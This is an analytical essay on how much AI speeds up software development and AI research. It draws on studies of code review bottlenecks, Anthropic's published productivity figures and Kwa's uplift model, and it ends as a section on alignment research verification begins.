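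Not all interval cancers are mistakes by the radiologist, because some tumours grow after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier images from 119 such cases in Switzerland. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

This makes a follow-up count less sensitive to changes in reviewers' performance. If 31% of interval cancers are visible misses and AI increased those misses by half, the total would rise by about 16%, which is within MASAI's 20% limit. The Swedish share may differ from the Swiss one, and MASAI's estimate points towards fewer interval cancers. Software teams have the same problem, because a failure after release may come from a later change elsewhere rather than a defect the reviewer could have seen.

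Because interval cancers are rare, the researchers calculated that MASAI needed 100,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, notes that even the rise in cancers found at screening was not clearly distinguishable from chance in the first 80,033 participants. The rise became clear only in the full trial.

A large software company could copy the design by randomly assigning proposed changes to two groups. In one group, AI would score each change for risk, and low-risk changes would go to one reviewer and high-risk changes to two. In the other, every change would go to two reviewers. If 1% of changes normally caused a later failure, the company would need about 39,000 changes in each group to rule out a rise to 1.2% with 80% power, assuming AI made no real difference. It would also have to trace every failure to the change that caused it. The Swedish researchers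 could use a cancer registry to connect each diagnosis with a screening, but few software companies keep records that complete.

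## When review becomes the bottleneck in software firms

Most software firms log when each change was written, reviewed and released. Researchers have used these logs to study how the rest of a firm's work changes when AI speeds up coding. They mostly find that the amount of code rises much faster than the amount of finished software, and that reviewers have more to read.

### Why a faster step need not mean a faster whole

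Suppose writing the code takes 40% of the time needed to finish a change, review takes 30%, and everything else, such as planning and release, takes the remaining 30%. AI then makes the writing three times faster. If the old total is 1, the new total is:

0.40 ÷ 3 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.733

The whole job is 1 ÷ 0.733 = 1.36 times faster. Even if writing took no time, 0.60 of the old total would remain, so the job could be at most 1.67 times faster. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster.

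Now suppose the AI-written code also takes half as long again to review:

0.40 ÷ 3 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.883

The gain falls to 1.13 times. If review took 89% longer, there would be no gain left.

A share of 40% for writing code may be too high. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code together at roughly 25–35% of the development cycle. Doing that work three times as fast would make the whole cycle 1.20 to 1.30 times as fast, if review time did not grow.

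These calculations follow a single change from start to finish. When different people write and review, the team's output also depends on how many changes the reviewers can review. Suppose they can review 12 a week. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time in weeks from submission to approval is 1 ÷ (12 − submissions per week).

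| Changes submitted per week | Average time to approval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 working days |
| 10 | 2.5 working days |
| 11 | 5 working days |
| 11.5 | 10 working days |

Increasing submissions by 15%, from 10 to 11.5, quadruples the time to approval. Above 12, the queue grows every week, and the firm has to put more people on review or spend less human time on each change.

Writing code faster can even reduce output. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how errors that reviewers miss lead to later repairs, which also need review. If reviewers are at their limit of 15 changes a week and a fifth of those are repairs, 12 are new work. If less reliable code raises the share of repairs to two fifths, only 9 are new work, however fast developers write code.

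### Several hundred firms that adopted coding agents

Chen and Stratton tested whether extra code leads to extra software, using records from Jellyfish, whose platform tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, calendar meetings and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program.

The study used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code as people typed, had raised pull requests by only 5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

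Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which are tasks whose code is in use. The count did not increase significantly, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but larger ones, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

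Review became slower at the same time. Reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision almost doubled.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, with data up to August 2026. The new sample has 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), by the newsletter writer Woodruff, gives the main results.

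| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise, above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% from submission to approval |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the limit given in the August version. The sample of firms changed, and the data now include five more months of newer tools. Either change could explain the higher estimate. "No more finished software" is therefore an outdated summary of this research, although resolved issues still rose only about 38% as much as pull requests.

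Some of the extra review time was probably spent waiting. Woodruff reports that the active part of a review, after a reviewer has started, took 58.5% longer. If that were all working time, the longer reviews and a 35.7% increase in pull requests would together have more than doubled review work. But Chen and Stratton estimate that the labor spent on review rose by 43.4%, while the labor spent on coding fell by 22.7%. The active part presumably includes days when the author was revising the change.

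Hiring may not remove the bottleneck quickly, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. AI review tools haven't removed it yet either. About 79% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton also ran a five-year simulation, in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year simulations deserve little trust as forecasts, but the gap between the two figures shows how much money firms could believe they are losing to careful review.

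Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra errors, which would make the slower reviews worthwhile. Woodruff also points out that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

### From lines of code to releases

The largest study of individual developers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found an even wider gap between code and finished software. It followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The two had to be about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. The researchers used the earlier year because many apparent non-users were using AI privately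 by the time agents spread.

The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

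The measured uplift would be over 1,600% in lines of code but only 30% in releases. Neither is an accurate measure of useful output, because AI tends to write long code and a single release can contain more features than it used to.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

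A simplified version of one stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let *X* be the amount of code coming in and *H* the human effort, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important:

output = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is only 26% higher than at the start, so doubling the code already gives about four-fifths of the possible benefit of faster coding.

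Amdahl's law gives a similar result. A post about the paper on the blog Muratbuffalo, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), uses it to calculate what share of the work AI must have accelerated to produce the observed gain in releases. The share was 35% for autocomplete and 32% for agents that work alongside the developer. Both are within the 25–35% that writing and testing are said to take up, though the calculation uses the number of commits as a rough measure of coding speed.

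The study is weaker evidence about review in particular, because many other things stand between a commit and a release. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, compliance and infrastructure among them. It also reports that in June 2026 Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as the steps that now slow the team down.

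Some of the gap may also close by itself. Quartz (2026) notes that code can ship months after someone writes it and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study covers public projects, not companies' internal software, where Chen and Stratton's data are strongest.

Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications increased overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

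### One company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

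The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the company announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further with use.

He and colleagues also used a staggered difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, but they compared developers instead of firms. They estimated a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so the comparison cannot show its cause. The effect of AI is therefore between 1.46 times, if AI caused none of the rest, and 2.09 times, if it caused all of it.

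The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

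Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, doubling the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total also grew, these percentages understate how much code went unread. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026:

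| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but nearly three times as many got an approval without comment, and nine times as many got no human review. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but because the load per reviewer had doubled, many were probably quick.

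Here, as in Chen and Stratton's study, developers submitted more code than reviewers could handle in their usual way. The results look like opposites, since Chen and Stratton found that reviewers commented more and took longer. The typical firm in the Jellyfish data seems to have kept its standards and accepted a longer queue. The company in He's study let much of the work bypass human reviewers, which helped it merge twice as many changes. Its measure of success, merged pull requests, counts an unread change the same as one a colleague examined for an hour.

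### Two explanations for the flat revert rate

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if less human review let more errors through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

One explanation is that much of the human review was redundant. Half of all pull requests already passed without a comment before the target, and reviewers may rarely have found anything serious in them. Automated reviewers may also catch most of what people used to catch. If so, the company saved its engineers a great deal of time with little downside.

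The other explanation is that the errors exist but have not surfaced. The revert rate misses problems that nobody has noticed and problems that developers patch instead of undoing the change. Human review was also lightest near the end of the study, so there was less time for errors to appear in the changes that people checked least.

Two details in He and colleagues' data make the second explanation harder to dismiss. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share of pull requests fell only because all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Customers are still affected by the larger number of failures. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The additional fixes may be repairs to new AI-written code, or developers may finally have had time for old bugs. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but He and colleagues did not have access to it. They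 conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but leave open whether it has declined more slowly.

The quickest way to distinguish between the explanations would be for experienced engineers to review a random sample of the changes that the company is about to merge without human review. The engineers would not see the automated verdict. If they found no serious defects in 300 changes, the true rate of serious defects would probably be below 1%, not counting any that the engineers missed. At 40 minutes per change, the reviews would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. The sample has to be random because the company probably lets its simplest changes skip review, and those would look safe under either explanation.

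A blind re-audit of changes merged before and after the target would show whether more errors now get through. Auditors would need to recheck about 430 changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share with a serious defect. The company should also trace each outage to the change that caused it and compare failure rates between the two periods for changes of the same age. The flat revert rate would be falsely reassuring if the newer changes began to fail more often only after six or twelve months.

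### Human and AI reviewers on GitHub

Whether automated review can replace human review depends partly on how useful its comments are. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations, each about a specific block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025.

Developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. If judging a suggestion takes two minutes, a developer spends about 3.5 minutes per adopted human suggestion and 12 minutes per adopted agent suggestion. This leaves out the time people spend writing suggestions, which agents save. Adoption is also an imperfect sign of quality, since developers can ignore a machine more easily than a colleague who has to approve the change. The code grew longer and more complex after developers adopted an agent's suggestion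 than after they adopted a person's.

More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or possible improvements. Human reviewers also explained how the project worked and asked why the author had chosen a design. A firm that drops human review may lose this exchange with no change in its revert rate, and later have fewer people who know the code well enough to review it.

People also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing code by other people. He et al. found that AI-written changes at their company took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author. Both differences could partly reflect harder tasks for the AI-written code. The first estimate also rests on a small part of the data, since a person reviewed an agent's code in only 2.3% of the GitHub conversations.

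The evidence conflicts even on whether people are checking agents' work more or less than before. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. This is the opposite of the trend at He's company and conflicts with the study of habituation among reviewers described in "Experiments on code review with AI help".

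Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, Agarwal and colleagues could count the developer as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code under the first definition and less under the second. The second, stricter definition makes more sense for safety-critical code, because the person who requested a change is likely to share any mistaken assumptions behind it.

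### What non-random adoption leaves uncertain

In all these studies, firms or developers chose when to start using AI. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of something else that changes for the adopters when they adopt.

A new project can produce the same pattern as a review bottleneck. Suppose a developer starts using an agent on the first day of a six-month project. For the first months, the logs would show code rising and releases staying flat, even if review took no time. Matching developers on their previous 12 weeks doesn't help, because the project hadn't begun. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, which offers some protection, since people also adopt those tools at the start of projects.

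This problem affects Chen and Stratton's results less because they compare whole firms, which have many projects at different stages. They argue that the adoption date depends largely on how long security and legal approval take, and that this has little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm that buys coding agents may reorganize its teams or tighten its review rules in the same months, and those decisions would then partly explain the slower reviews.

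At He's company, early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. Even after allowing for this, estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Sharing reviewers also makes it harder to compare teams that use AI with teams that don't. If a team using AI submits twice as many changes, its reviewers have less time for a team without AI, whose work slows down too. Comparing the two teams would then understate how much AI slows down review. A company could avoid this by grouping together teams that review each other's code and randomly choosing which group gets the next generation of agents first. Many companies introduce new tools in stages anyway, so randomizing the order would take little extra effort.

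## What AI companies' own speed-up figures measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic released several in 2026, and they range from 4 times to over 45 times because they measure different things. None measures how much faster people can check work.

| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | How useful the lines are |
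| Over 45 times, third quarter of 2026 | Daily volume of code per engineer, compared with 2024 | How useful the code is |
| 4 times, March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, compared with no AI | Whether the staff are right |
| 26%, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, as rated by Anthropic's own models | Whether the work went faster |

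The 8-fold figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June. Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. These are averages over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so they don't describe a typical engineer. If nine out of ten engineers merged as much as before and the tenth merged 71 times as much, the average would still be 8 times the earlier level.

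Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) attributes the 45-fold figure to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The jump from 8 to 45 within one quarter is far steeper than the earlier trend. Newer models may explain much of it, but the definition also seems to have changed, from merged code per contributor to contributed code per engineer. If AI led more staff outside engineering to write a little code, they would have held down the figure per contributor but not the figure per engineer.

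Line counts are also a mediocre guide to effort. In METR's analysis of its own staff's transcripts, line counts explained about 46% of the variation in the estimated time that tasks would have taken by hand.

Staff were polled about their output on projects that they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the median answer of 4, partly because developers in METR's first trial overestimated theirs. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported a gain of 50%.

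*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the 26% figure in September. This figure is a share of work and can't be read as a speed, because the same share is compatible with different changes in output. If Claude took over 26% of the projects that people used to lead, total output might not have changed at all. If people led as much as before and Claude's projects were additional, output would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as high.

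Results also depend on which cases a model rates. Anthropic had Claude judge whether an AI or a researcher had proposed the better next step in a research session. At 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, Claude preferred the best AI's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the AI's suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran the second test to check for bias in the judge, and the low result is reassuring. But anyone who saw only the 64% would greatly overestimate how often the AI is better.

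The closest comparison for OpenAI is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, without AI, each change merged into the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, their output for the day would, by these estimates, have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Estimating hours avoids some of the problems with counting lines of code, but needlessly long code still raises the estimate because it takes longer to reproduce. OpenAI's own count of experiments per researcher has a different weakness, because the company's computing power grew over the same period.

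### From 8 times the code to 2.83 times the research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so a researcher who produces 8 times as much code doesn't produce 8 times as much research. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model that uses the increase in code to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything they do.

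The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes pessimistically that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code output rises by a factor *M*, then:

researcher uplift = *M*^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

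Kwa chose one half for β because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. The result is sensitive to this choice. The uplift would be exactly 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 1.68 if they had spent a quarter. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* put writing and testing code at 25–35% of software development in general. AI researchers may well spend a larger share of their time coding, but Anthropic could replace the guess with a measurement.

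### Why the estimate holds at 8 and fails at 45

The Cobb–Douglas formula also fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. The true value could be lower, or it could be higher, for instance if running ten experiments is as good as choosing the right one.

Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ. Let *g* be the speed-up per hour of coding and *U* the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then:

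*U* = (β × *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* at 8, the uplift hardly depends on σ, because a large speed-up on less valuable work has almost the same effect as a small speed-up on more valuable work. If σ is 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, and researchers cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce 8 times as much code in a third of the hours, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and the time this frees for other work brings the uplift to 2.75. If σ is 2, code is so useful that researchers spend 83% of their time on it, so they need only 4.8 times the speed to produce the same amount, and the uplift is 2.91.

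This near-cancellation depends on the size of *M*. For values of σ close to 1, Kwa derives:

change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, which makes *M* equal to *e*², or about 7.39. At 8 the bracket is still only 0.08. At 45 it is 3.44, about 40 times as large. Solving the two equations exactly for both of Anthropic's figures gives:

| Elasticity σ | Uplift if code output is 8 times | Uplift if code output is 45 times | Share of time spent coding at 45 times |
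|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% |

The newer figure is therefore compatible with anything from 3.7 to 12, before any correction for code quality. If Anthropic published the share of time its engineers now spend coding, outsiders could compare it with the last column to tell which row is closest to the truth.

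The argument assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time. A reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong suggested that this may amount to assuming that no code is wasted. That is doubtful when code takes so little effort to produce. Kwa rules out elasticities below about 0.5 because researchers would then have almost stopped coding, yet Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for developers on GitHub. Both could be right if developers write a lot of code that adds little.

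### Wordy code and barely useful code

AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. Kwa estimated this difference from METR's first trial, using the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for the extra lines, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.09.

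The models in that trial date from early 2025, so Kwa also looked at when Anthropic's code output grew. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa's impression is that later models are not much wordier. If so, most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level is real. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase had been all padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, which implies an uplift of 1.8. This reasoning is weaker for the 45-fold figure, because people who no longer have time to read the code won't notice how long it has become.

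Some code does something new but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that draws the links between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Suppose half of the new code is like this and is worth a tenth as much per line as ordinary code. Then 8 times as much code is worth 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 times as much, and the uplift again falls to about 2.1.

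The sanity check is harder to value than the web page. It is valuable because it sometimes finds an error, so a check that finds nothing looks like wasted effort. Discounting all such code would undervalue verification, but counting it in full would reward people for running checks that could never fail. The only way to tell how much the checks are worth is to record how often they catch a real error.

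Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter who counts as a contributor. Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely, with a central estimate of around 2.5. They disagree about how much of the increase in code is real, which outsiders can't observe.

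### The smaller gain on high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would have serious consequences. To allow for this, Kwa divided coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes work. An 8-fold speed-up on low-stakes code would therefore mean a 2-fold speed-up on high-stakes code. Kwa also assumed that neither kind of work can easily replace the other.

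| Share of coding time that was low-stakes before AI | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

The uplift falls from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66. When Kwa also divides the code output by 1.83 to allow for wordiness, the range becomes 1.84 to 2.08.

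Safety-critical verification is high-stakes work, so the third column is more relevant to it than the headline uplift. But Kwa assumed the one-third ratio and did not measure it. Suppose that half of coding time was low-stakes before AI and that AI gives no speed-up on high-stakes code. Under the same model, people can still produce 8 times as much code if they write low-stakes code 64 times as fast, and the researcher uplift is still 1.78. A company could therefore report a large overall gain even if an hour of careful checking achieved no more than before.

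People would still get more checking done in that case. Routine code would take so little time that they would move most of their coding hours to high-stakes work and complete 78% more of it. This benefit comes from freeing people's time, and it depends on managers letting them spend that time on checking.

The amount of code that needs checking grows too. In the row where half of coding time was low-stakes, output rises 11.8-fold for low-stakes code and 4.2-fold for high-stakes code. If the high-stakes work consisted of checking the low-stakes code, each line would get about a third as much checking as before. Anthropic has already reported that human code review has become a bottleneck.

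Much verification isn't coding. Reading a test report and deciding whether it supports a safety claim counts as "other work" in the model, which rests on the deliberately cautious assumption that such work gets no faster. If AI made all other work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, but the increase wouldn't show whether engineers were checking evidence faster or only writing emails faster.

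### Faster researchers and faster research

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment seemed much more modest than any of these estimates. According to Kwa, Anthropic wrote in the document published with Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic also saw the gain mainly in engineering and less in research judgement.

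The two are compatible because research also needs computing power. A researcher who designs experiments three times as fast may still have to wait for the machines to run them. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

To isolate the contribution of AI, computing power stays fixed, so the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then becomes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The same conversion works for the other estimates:

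| Basis of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's guess about real code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Wordier code and a smaller gain on high-stakes code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Smaller gain on high-stakes code only | 2.33–2.66 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Simple model | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Median estimate by Anthropic's staff | 4 | 2.1 |

A figure of 1.77 is hardly well short of 2, so Anthropic's statement fits the corrected estimates better. The statement doesn't fit the staff's median of 4 unless they overestimated their gains, as Anthropic suspected. But the exponents are uncertain. If the exponent on researchers' work were 0.7 instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would already double the pace. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its April statement, so nobody outside the company can check which explanation is right.

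Anthropic has since changed its assessment. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build. On 9 November, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

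The best outside estimate comes from METR, which found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which Greenblatt's formula would convert to a researcher uplift of 2.7. The agreement with Kwa is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since both calculations involve several guesses.

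People who have read the same evidence disagree about when the pace doubled. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version was less certain. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

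For verification, the main limitation of METR's estimate is that it tracks how well models do on benchmarks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Those tasks take the least effort to check. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on them while people took as long as ever to establish whether a new model is safe to release.

### What a company would have to publish about verification

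A company that wanted to show that AI speeds up its verification work would have to report hours and errors together. Suppose it published these figures for serious defects in its code:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per month | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours people spent checking them | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious defects that escaped | 20 | 200 |
| Hours of checking per change | 1.00 | 0.25 |
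| Escaped defects per 100 changes | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Only the first row gives the kind of figure that Anthropic publishes now. In the second row, checking has become four times as fast per change, and in the third, ten times as many defects reach users. For each change, the company saves 0.75 hours and lets through 0.005 more defects, so the break-even point is 0.75 ÷ 0.005 = 150 hours per defect. A company that knows what its past incidents cost could tell from this whether it has gained.

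The count of escaped defects is the hardest figure to get right, because it needs equal follow-up times and blind re-audits. The hours have to include time spent on false alarms and on AI reviews that people repeated because they didn't trust them. To show that AI caused the improvement, the company would also have to randomize which review teams get its next model first.

The closest figure Anthropic has published comes from an analysis of past incidents on claude.ai. An automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before release. This result is useful because all of those bugs had passed the checks the company used at the time. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the review would have raised, so readers can't work out how many hours of checking each caught bug would have taken. The analysis also leaves out bugs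 that hadn't yet caused an incident.

Two more numbers would make the existing figures easier to interpret. One is the share of working time that people spent on coding, checking and other work before AI, and the share they spend now, which would replace the guesses for β and σ in Kwa's model. The other is the share of AI-written code still in use after a few months, which would help separate real output from padding and abandoned projects. For the 26% figure, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and publish how often their ratings match the model's.

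Confidentiality is a weaker obstacle here than for research results. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help other developers move faster. A competitor would learn very little about how to train a model from the hours spent checking each change, expressed as a multiple of the 2024 level. Escape rates are more sensitive, since they could embarrass a company or interest attackers, but an outside evaluator could examine the records and publish only the ratio.

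## Alignment research where the results are hard to check

AI companies expect AI to speed up alignment research as well as coding. Whether it does depends partly on how much work it takes to check the results, which varies with what people can check them against.

| What people can check a result against | Example of a question | When they get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark, which is a fixed test with a score | Does this training make a small chatbot agree less often with users' mistakes? | Within hours |
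| Experts' judgement | Is this experiment on deception worth four months of a researcher's time? | After experts have read the proposal, if they agree |
| Later events | Will a model more capable than any before it behave well once millions of people use it? | After its release |

One project can raise all three questions. Suppose a company trains a model to be more honest and its score on an honesty benchmark rises. Experts have to judge whether the benchmark measures honesty, and researchers can find out whether the training still works on later models only by trying it on them.

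The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith separates benchmark work, which he calls "number-go-up" research, from ordinary experimental science and from conceptual research, such as working out how future AI systems might fail. He thinks conceptual research is the hardest to hand over to AI because usually no experiment or proof shows whether it is right.

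### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

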